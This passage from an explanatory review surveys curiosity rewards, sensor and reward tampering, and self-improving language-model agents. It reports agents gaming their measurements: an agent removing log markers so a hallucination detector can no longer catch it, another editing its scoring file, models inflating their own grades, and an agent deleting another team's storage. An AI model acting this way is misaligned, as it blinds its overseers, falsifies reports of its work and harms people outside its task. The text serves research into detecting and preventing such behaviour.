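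*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a smaller world in which the permanent reward is easy to calculate. In half of a 30 by 30 grid, every visit shows 200 fresh random bits. Even the best guess, 0.5 for each bit, leaves a prediction error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent that has learned everything about the grid would still earn that much reward per step by standing in the random half.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and soon afterwards suggested rewarding decreases in the error instead, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). With the second reward, an agent eventually gets no reward for observing random bits, because its prediction error cannot keep falling. *Curiosity-Critic* builds on this idea.

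Another defence, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, resembles SUGARL's guessing network. It trains a network to infer the agent's action from consecutive observations, and measures surprise only in the features that this network uses. This excludes leaves moving in the wind, which the agent does not control. The defence fails if the agent has a remote control, because the random images then depend on its actions. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) instead extracts the unpredictable part of each outcome after it occurs and gives it to the predictor as an extra input. The remaining error reflects only what the agent could still learn.

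*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies TV-watching as reward hacking, because the agent collects reward without gaining any useful information. It is usually not reward-input tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the camera shows the TV accurately and the designer expected the agent to point it at different things. The problem is that the reward rule treats noise as novelty, much as Layzell's scoring rule rewarded noisy circuits. A robot that loosened its camera cable to fill the picture with static would be tampering. Both behaviors would earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to prefer watching the TV to damaging its sensor.

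### The dark room

Rewarding predictability leads to the opposite problem. The free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here has a technical meaning:

surprise = −log p(o | m)

where p(o | m) is the probability of observation o under the organism's model of the world, m. Critics object that such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it is hard to predict.

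Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the model used to compute it. A human's model, shaped by evolution, predicts light, food and company. An empty room and growing hunger are improbable under that model, so a person who stays there becomes increasingly surprised. An animal adapted to caves might be comfortable there.

The reply works if some of the creature's expectations stay fixed. If m adapts fully to recent experience, a long enough stay makes darkness the most probable observation, and the objection applies again. With fixed expectations, m also acts as a goal, because it determines which observations the creature will seek. The designer of an artificial agent has to write those expectations. A bench robot that expects to see five diamonds in the bin could meet that expectation by sorting stones or by holding up a photograph of five diamonds.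 Later versions of the theory also assign value to actions that are likely to reduce uncertainty, which gives the creature a reason to switch on the light.

### Rewarding expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much an observation should reduce uncertainty about some particular unknown. Obando, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning*, use it as the reward for a camera with a single light detector. The camera projects a pattern of bright and dark squares onto a scene, measures the total light that returns, and chooses the next pattern. For an unknown image x, a pattern h and a reading y, the expected gain is

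EIG(h) = H(x) − E_y[ H(x | y, h) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Even an image of 64 pixels allows more than 10¹⁹ patterns, which is too many to compare at every step. Obando and colleagues therefore train a policy that turns the current beliefs directly into a pattern. The reward is the total gain over all the measurements. Choosing the most informative pattern at each step can give a lower total, because a less informative first reading sometimes makes the later ones more useful.

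The same quantity can be written another way:

EIG = H(y) − H(y | x)

This is the unpredictability of the reading minus the part that would remain for someone who already knew x. It shows how this reward differs from the other two. The table applies it to the sorting robot, where x is the type of one stone.

| What the robot observes | Unpredictability of the reading, in bits | Part that is noise | Expected information gain |
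|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A TV that is black or white at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new stone through sensor A (80% accurate) | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| A new stone through sensor B (95% accurate) | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| The same stone again through sensor B | 0.453 | 0.286 | 0.167 |

A robot that seeks unpredictable readings values a new stone no more than the TV, and it prefers the TV to a stone it has already seen. A robot that avoids surprise chooses the wall, whose readings are predictable. A robot that maximizes expected information gain looks at a new stone through the better sensor, and the expected gain falls as the robot becomes more certain.

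Rewarding expected information gain also removes a motive for damaging the sensor. Static and a lens cap both garble the image in Blackwell's sense, so neither can raise the expected information gain. But static raises a reward for prediction error, and a lens cap raises a reward for predictability.

Like Keshvari and colleagues' uncertainty reward, this protection works only if the robot's model of its sensor is correct. If someone tapes a picture to the lens and the model does not account for it, the robot will compute a positive gain from readings that carry no information.

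The choice of x also determines whether a TV can still trap the agent. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a reward that would not trap an agent in front of a TV flipping between a few preset images, but could if the TV kept showing new ones. Information gain has the same problem if x includes whatever is on the TV, because every new image then reduces some uncertainty. If x includes only the types of the stones, the agent gets no reward for watching the TV.

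## Experiments in which agents can change the reward's inputs

In most of the studies of learned gaze, the main reward came from a stored label, a recording or a simulator, which the agent could not alter. Other experiments let the agent change what the evaluator sees. A well-known early case arose by accident in a project that used people as evaluators.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the written reward function with human choices between pairs of short video clips. Their program fits a reward function to those choices and trains the agent to maximize it, while people keep comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

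The same post describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, points out that the human judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. From there, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, and moving in front is far easier to learn. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

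Like the bench robot that piles diamonds on top of rocks, the hand arranged the scene so that an accurate image misled the evaluator. It did not touch the camera. OpenAI does not report how often this happened, so the case shows only that training on human judgement can go wrong in this way.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related failure, with a neural network in place of the human judges. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight camera frames. Training on that score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. The share of attempts that failed because the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the same training took its reward from the simulator's record of the drawers instead, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer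 rate barely changed.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer's score and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

Their explanation is that most failed attempts barely move anything and score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores well above the typical failure, and training makes it more common even if real successes score higher still. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have seen it rise and missed the problem. However, the frames showed which drawer had opened, so Robometer misjudged images that contained the information it needed, which the robot hand's judges lacked.

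### Reward stored in movable blocks

Researchers have also built environments for studying tampering directly. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a 3D simulator that was one of the first of these for deep reinforcement learning. It took many ideas from Botworld, a 2014 platform. Several earlier grid worlds had included forms of tampering as special rules, whereas in REALab tampering follows from the ordinary physics of pushing and carrying things.

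In a normal simulator, no action can affect how the reward reaches the agent. REALab instead writes the reward into the room as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads it from there. Moving the base block falsifies every later reading, while moving the other block falsifies only the next one, because the program soon puts that block back in its place.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which is mainly about a training method meant to remove the motive for tampering, compared several agents on an apple-collecting task. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and standing on a sensor unlocks a room with a large apple worth 10. One agent learned from reward readings that reached it through movable blocks. It went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Another agent, which imitated demonstrations, collected apples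 and left the blocks alone, although the demonstrations also reached it through blocks.

A third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and always tried to get the highest value at the next step. It collected apples as intended until collecting one brought it next to a block. It then picked up the block, because this immediately raised the value it read.

The simulator separately records how many apples the agent collected, so researchers can compare the true score with the one the agent received. They can also measure the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read. These measurements do not show whether the agent moved a block for the reward or bumped into it on the way to an apple, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

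They also had to adjust how far the blocks were from the apples. When the blocks were too far away, agents did not explore enough to find out that moving them had an effect. An agent that never tampers in such a test may not have discovered how.

### Blocked cameras and faulty sensors

Newer environments are mostly simpler than REALab and make the shortcut easier to measure. In Camera Dropbox (*MONA*, 2025), an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, though the designers want it to push in only one. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with another box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that ordinary reinforcement learning led to this kind of cheating 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. The reward does not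 depend on the camera's picture. Blocking the camera prolongs the episode, which gives the agent time to collect more of a badly written reward.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells earns reward for every cell that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. After training, the sensor counted 23 clean cells out of a possible 24, although no dirt had reached the bin. Osei also wrote two policies by hand. One covered all the dirt and scored 24.0, and the other delivered dirt to the bin and scored 23.9. Covering dirt also takes fewer steps.

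*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds sensor faults to simulated robots. One robot triggers a fault in its optical sensor when it runs fast with its front close to the ground. Another overloads its motion sensor by hitting the ground hard while moving forward. Each fault increases the robot's reward. Random movement rarely triggers either fault, but ordinary learning algorithms still ended up exploiting them. Because the researchers wrote these bonuses into the reward themselves, the tests show that learners can find a hidden bonus but not how a real sensor would fail.

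### A reward that the agent can reset

In these environments, the shortcut earns more reward, or earns it sooner, than the intended behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a reward with a fixed maximum, which should leave little to gain from tampering. The agent's tasks are small grid-world puzzles. In DoorKey, it has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. A solution earns up to 1 point, and slower solutions earn less.

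The agent also has three internal needs, inspired by biological drives such as hunger. They are needs to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need, h, starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step, and falls when the matching event occurs. Metoyer adds up the squares of the needs to get the total drive, D, and rewards the agent for reducing it:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

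The agent loses reward as its needs grow and gains reward when it relieves them. Over an episode of T steps, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Everything between the first and last terms cancels. D can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer proves that the cap also holds when later rewards count for less.

In some of the experiments, an action that normally does nothing resets all three needs to zero. This is tampering with the reward's input in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it changes the needs used to calculate the reward but not the formula. Pressing the reset at the start of an episode gives the full reward of 0.75. Later presses only recover reward the agent has lost as its needs grew, so the reset cannot keep adding to the total reward forever, as a noisy TV can.

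Metoyer trained 20 agents with different random seeds in each setting and counted an agent as successful if it solved at least 90% of its puzzles near the end of training. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and whether the training algorithm, PPO, normalized (rescaled) its learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Puzzle and setting | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
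|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow needs, with normalization | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow needs, no normalization | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, with normalization | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, no normalization | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow needs, with normalization | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, 71 of 80 agents succeeded without the reset and only 2 of 80 with it.

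The needs helped as long as the agent could not reset them. With normalization and the task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey. Adding slow-growing needs raised this to 20, but letting agents reset those needs lowered it to 1, fewer than with no needs at all. Without normalization, no agent learned from the task reward alone, so those runs cannot show whether resettable needs are worse than none.

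Penalizing each press of the reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents succeeded, and with penalties of 0.1 and 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1. Agents still learned more slowly with the 0.1 penalty than they did without a reset action.

### The best policy still solves the puzzle

The agents preferred the reset to the puzzle even though it didn't give more reward. An agent that never solves the puzzle can earn at most 0.75. An agent that presses the reset once and then walks to the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions to DoorKey, earns about 1.7. It gets 0.75 for the press and about 0.98 for the goal, and loses at most about 0.03 as slow-growing needs build up again.

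Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle. In every layout, some solution with one or two presses earned a discounted return of at least 1.46, while the trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7. In a smaller version of the puzzle with slow needs, the best policy gained only 0.012 by using the reset.

A causal influence diagram would correctly show that the agent has an incentive to use the reset. But that incentive is weak and gives the agent no reason to abandon the puzzle; the failure came from how PPO learned.

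The agents that could use the reset never developed a clear strategy, and their choices remained almost as varied as random ones. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. The reset made up 6% to 27% of their actions, depending on the setting, compared with the 14% expected from choosing randomly among the seven actions.

Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the frequent small rewards for pressing the reset may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. An agent acting at random would press the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which would keep its needs low and earn most of the 0.75. The logs fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, but most seem to have done so by chance. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the puzzle first.

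Agents also wasted effort without the reset. When needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents, including 18 of 20 in one setting, repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. This relieved one need while the other two rose to nearly their maximum, so the agents lost reward overall. In KeyCorridor, agents did the same early in training, but almost all of them stopped.

The reset has a large effect in both puzzles, but the evidence comes from one author, one algorithm and two small grid worlds. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a lot for agents that stayed nearly random. The experimenter also gave agents the reset as a free action that was always available, whereas REALab's agents had to walk to the blocks.

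Metoyer published the code and wrote down predictions before each main round of training. The paper reports all 23 hypotheses, including the nine that failed. The prediction dates are self-reported, and the check that the best policy solves the puzzle came after the experiments.

### Searching for better drives

A designer might use search to look for needs that are harder to exploit. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer used an outer loop to choose the agent's needs. The agent could have needs related to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a rate of growth, so the search had 12 numbers to set.

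One search used CMA-ES, the algorithm that Tiwary and colleagues used to evolve eyes, and another drew the numbers at random. Metoyer tested 120 sets of needs in each search and trained six agents with each set, three on DoorKey and three on a puzzle called UnlockPickup. The score was the average success rate over the whole of training, so agents that learned earlier scored higher. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each of the top three sets from each search, for a total of 1,560 training runs.

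After retraining, all three random finalists scored higher than every CMA-ES finalist. The CMA-ES finalists fell from 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676 to 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497, while the random finalists rose from 0.610, 0.584 and 0.510 to 0.632, 0.626 and 0.619. Picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, which could explain why the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell but not why the random finalists' scores rose. The new random seeds may also have been easier or harder for particular candidates.

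Metoyer took the best set of needs from each search and trained new agents with them, including on a harder version of KeyCorridor that neither search had used. The table shows the average learning scores.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | Harder KeyCorridor (not in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
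| Needs from the random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Needs from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Needs designed by hand in the first study | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The CMA-ES needs transferred better to the new puzzle than the random-search needs, but the tests showed no clear difference between them on the two puzzles used in the search. The average also doesn't show that only 4 of 20 agents with the CMA-ES needs mastered the new puzzle, compared with all 20 with the hand-designed ones.

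The hand-designed needs had an advantage there because they responded only to the key and the locked door. The CMA-ES needs rewarded agents for the first door or box of any kind and then gave no more reward. Metoyer suggests that agents may have used up this reward before they reached the locked door, though the saved records are not enough to confirm this.

Finally, Metoyer trained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES needs and added the reset, which the search had not included. The average learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that other agents had reached with the task reward alone. Four of 20 agents succeeded, down from all 20. The agents collected an average of 0.637 from their needs, almost all of the 0.640 available.

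This study has stronger safeguards against selective reporting than the first one. Metoyer put the plan and its statistical tests in a public repository before the search began, and the paper also reports the tests that failed. Its evidence on tampering is still narrow because it covers only one set of needs, one puzzle and a reset that carries no penalty.

### What carries over to sensor design

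Neither of Metoyer's studies searched over sensor designs. The needs are numbers inside the agent's program, and the reset changes them without affecting any measurement of the outside world. In the second study, the outer loop chose which events the agent found rewarding. The outer loop's score came from the simulator's record of solved puzzles, which neither the needs nor the reset could falsify. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether an outer loop would choose a sensor that inflates the loop's score.

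The first study does apply to the inner loop of co-design. The formula for the best sensor assumes that training finds the best policy for each design. If the agent's training reward depends on a sensor that the agent can easily cover or reset, training may produce a policy much worse than the best one. An outer loop that counts real successes would then give that design a low score, even if the sensor provides excellent information. This is the opposite of the error with sensor C, which showed every stone as a diamond and scored too high.

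The second study shows why an outer loop with an accurate score may still choose a vulnerable design. If nothing in the simulator can cover a camera, an exposed camera and a protected one will score the same. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the search. This seems sensible but is untested, and it would only address exploits the designer has thought of. The lesson about retraining finalists applies to sensors with little change, since a sensor can win because its agents happened to learn well.

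No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a free search over sensors with a score that those sensors can distort. Luo and colleagues trained policies on rewards from camera images, but their search did not include the cameras. The study of cameras for self-driving cars comes closest, but its designers guarded against the distortion in advance.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run in a simulator. A search would choose where to place the camera over the sorting robot's bin, scoring each position by the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks visible in the image. The simulator would also calculate a true score from everything in the bin, which the search would not use. If the visible score kept rising while the true score stayed level or fell, the search would be selecting camera positions that hide rocks.

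## Language-model agents that edit their own tools and records

The missing camera experiment has a close counterpart in software, where an agent can change what it observes by editing a file. A language-model agent combines a large language model, which is a neural network that continues text, with an ordinary program that connects the model to everything else. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the scaffold, and many other researchers call it the harness. It contains the agent's instructions, memory and tools, and the logic that determines what happens next.

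The model can read only the text that the harness places in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. The harness is therefore the agent's observation channel. In the formula o = O(s; φ), s includes every file on the computer, and φ includes the code of the tool that opens them. If that tool cuts off files after 100 lines, the model can't see a bug on line 300. Ren and colleagues write that changing the scaffold reshapes the agent's "effective observation and action semantics", so one edit can alter both what the agent sees and what it can do.

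### Learning what to keep in context

Most agents add every thought, action and result to their context, according to *MEMENTO* (2026), so a long enough task fills the context window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the agent saves notes and starts a new window with only those notes. Context folding also keeps the steps since the latest note.

Both methods discard information. Good's theorem implies that this could never help an agent that makes perfect use of what it reads. But *Continuous Context Management* (2026) notes that language models can perform worse as their inputs grow longer or include irrelevant material, so they may do better with less input.

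*CTXAgent* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models with a compaction tool failed to detect, without prompting, that their context had degraded. One solution is to train a separate model to decide when to clear the context. *ARC* (2026) trains such a model on worked examples, independently of the model that acts.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, instead let the acting model edit its context however it likes. If c_t is the context at step t and f is the model's output, an ordinary agent follows the first rule below and theirs follows the second:

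c_{t+1} = c_t ⊕ f(c_t)

c_{t+1} = f(c_t)

The symbol ⊕ means appending new text. In the second rule, the model can replace the whole context by editing a file, and its next step starts from the edited version.

In one run, an agent directing several others kept a scoreboard of their progress and updated it 163 times while its context stayed below about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another agent wrote a loop that replaced old search results with a note that the search had found nothing relevant. If the loop misjudged a result, the context would hold a false record with nothing beside it to reveal the mistake.

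A small model that edits its own context had an accuracy of 28.8% on a test of research questions before reinforcement learning and 42.5% afterward. A model that used ordinary summaries and had the same training scored only 0.4 points lower, so editing the context added little accuracy. Its main benefit was a 39% reduction in computation.

The training reward depended on whether the agent completed the task. Successful attempts also earned a bonus of

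(c̄ − c) / c̄

where c is the computation that the attempt used and c̄ is the average for successful attempts at the same task. Shao and colleagues decided against rewarding the number of edits or the amount of text removed, because a model could collect that reward by deleting important information. With their reward, a bad edit raises the score only if the agent still succeeds. A grader that judged progress by reading the context file would lose this protection, because the model could write whatever the grader wanted to see.

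### Agents that rewrite their own code

A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each rewrite instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents whose language models never change. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring. A separate model reads the parent's log from a failed task and proposes one improvement. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, and the resulting child attempts a set of programming tasks. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code.

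After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. When the original agent wrote all the edits, the best score was 39%, so part of the gain came from letting improved agents make further improvements. Some edits improved the agents' observation channel. For example, the original file viewer always displayed the whole file, while later agents could ask for particular lines.

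Later systems make more of the harness editable. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let one unchanging model rewrite its prompts, tools and memory, and the procedure for rewriting them. The model did not control the scores or the choice of test tasks. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four sets of text-based games but did not improve in NetHack, which was too hard for the model and gave too little feedback to guide the search.

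### The hallucination study

Zhang and colleagues also used their system on a problem with the agents' own records. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without making the call. An agent that relies on such a result is acting on an observation it made up. In one case, the model reported that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run nothing.

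To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write special marker tokens into its log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitates earlier tool calls may copy the markers too, so the detector searched for them in the model's own output.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the detector found no invented tool calls, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough, because an agent that hallucinates in one is likely to do so in others. The agents could not see the checking functions while editing themselves and were instructed not to change the markers.

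The search ran for 150 iterations. An agent called node 96 achieved the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made hallucinations easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's text if no tool had run.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, and it recorded tool calls in a new format. The detector could therefore no longer catch invented results, and Zhang and colleagues report that the hallucination problem remained. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which could be mistaken for routine cleanup.

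Freedom to edit the log thus led one lineage to improve the instrument and the other to disable it, and the lineage that disabled it scored higher. Node 114 fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of reward-input tampering well. The scoring rule stayed the same, but it depended on a log that the agent's own code wrote, and the designers had explicitly ruled out changing the markers. Node 114 got its score by removing part of the instrument, unlike Layzell's evolved circuit, which used the oscilloscope as part of its solution.

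Node 96's remedy is hard to judge from its score alone. Deleting an invented result can improve the agent by keeping that result from misleading it. But if the deletion happens before the text reaches the detector, it also removes the evidence the detector needs. Zhang and colleagues had to look beyond the score to conclude that node 96 had not gamed it.

They also report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, but they give no rate for either condition, so it is unclear how much hiding the functions helped. Hiding them did not eliminate gaming, as node 114 shows.

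In the main SWE-bench experiments, by contrast, the benchmark's private tests checked the agent's repair to the software, so changing the agent's log could not make a failed repair pass. However, the model that proposed improvements could read those tests. It could have included the answers in its proposals, and the agent could have written them into its own code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorization.

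The improvements mostly carried over to new settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. The evidence is weaker for the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which gained only a little over one percentage point on that benchmark when it ran on either of two other models.

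### Looking for tampering in published runs

*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a test in which another self-improving system ran without its usual protections. The agent immediately targeted the file that computes the score, and the reported result was 100% on every measure. This was reward-function tampering because the agent targeted the scoring rule, whereas node 114 had changed only the rule's input.

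Other developers report better behaviour. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a script scanned every evaluation record and other agents examined the suspicious ones. The check confirmed no cases of cheating, though the grading tests arrived only after the agent had finished.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published runs of five systems for misaligned edits. In one example, a two-line change replaces an agent's measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. They classify each case by the stage at which it occurs (running an agent, evaluating it, selecting it, recording results or passing material to later versions) and by which of seven obligations it breaks.

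Real edits have no reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues first tested their auditors on planted examples. A language model inserted pairs of edits into real code changes, each pair consisting of a harmful and a harmless edit at the same spot. GPT 5.6 Luna, the model they later used on the real runs, flagged 74.9% of the harmful edits and 6.3% of the harmless ones.

In the real runs, it flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. The rates for the other four systems ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. The flagged problems often persisted in the best agent's ancestry.

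The audit's figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to conflict with the developers' manual inspection because the two checks differed in scope. The developers, Zhang and colleagues, were looking for memorized answers. The audit's categories also cover problems such as incomplete results and wrongly attributed data, and an edit can count as tampering even if it did not improve the agent's score.

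False alarms could also account for many of the flags. An auditor with an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each harmless edit would flag a change containing ten such edits 48% of the time. The audit is good evidence that self-improving systems produce many edits worth checking, but its percentages are not rates of proven cheating.

### Models that grade their own work

An agent can control its evaluator's input without editing any code if the evaluator relies on the agent's own grade. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a formal condition under which manipulating the measurement is always the best choice. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and one action, available in every state, manipulates the measurement to give a reward of 1. Honest work earns an average of at most r_task per step, which is below 1.

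An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The advantage of manipulation is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task

If honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward with each honest step, however much weight it gives to the future. The proof requires a trick that yields the maximum reward every time, but Metoyer's reset did so only once.

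Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarized news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score of the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward.

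Llama's self-assigned reward for its summaries rose to about 0.95, while their external score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the external score was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Inflation on summaries was already about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so linking the grade to the reward explains roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. The rest looks like ordinary overconfidence.

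Mistral still answered 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler possible explanation is that training put little pressure on the model to lose a skill it probably already had, because the self-grading condition neither rewarded nor penalized correct answers.

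The experimenters asked the models for a number and used it as the reward, so the models did not have to discover a hidden weakness. The result applies most directly to training methods that use a model's own judgement as the reward. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would find a way to distort a score it was not supposed to control.

### Shared records and current cheating rates

One agent's records often become another agent's observations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that used six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

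34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Self-improving systems pass logs and code from one version to the next, so a cheat might spread between versions in a similar way. Vaid studied teams of agents, not self-improving systems, but the result is a reason to be careful about which old records a new version can read.

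Cheating rates vary widely among current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate mentioned in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

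These rates cover more than tampering with observations. According to Faisal, cheating in this test includes interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a self-defeating way, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The space it freed was real, so an evaluator could have measured it accurately and still given the agent a good score.

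## Reward designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper

The self-editing agent that deleted the markers from its log scored well because its score depended on that log. A designer can guard the log, or change the reward so that distorting the log doesn't raise the agent's score. Researchers have proposed several rewards and training rules that take the second approach, which leaves the agent able to tamper but tries to remove its incentive to do so.

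### Rewarding the whole history

A robot's camera can show the same image of five diamonds whether the robot sorted five diamonds or taped a photograph to the lens, but the robot's actions differ in the two cases. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider a reward computed from the full history of observations and actions. They argue (Claim 7) that some reward of this kind avoids input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task.

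The argument is short. A deterministic policy π* prescribes exactly one action after each history, so anyone with the full history can check whether the agent has followed it. The reward can then be

Rₜ = 1 if aᵢ = π*(o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ) for every step i up to t, and 0 otherwise

In the diamond grid where the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, it earns this reward only by stepping up, stepping right and stopping. If it detours to the fake-diamond tile, it loses all later reward.

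Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that writing this reward requires knowing π*, and a designer who knew π* could install it without training the agent. A useful reward function would reward a finished job however the agent did it, but Claim 7 doesn't help designers find one. The claim's condition can also fail. A sorting robot with sensor C, which shows every stone as a diamond, has no reliable policy, so the claim does not apply to it.

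### Rewarding what the agent believes
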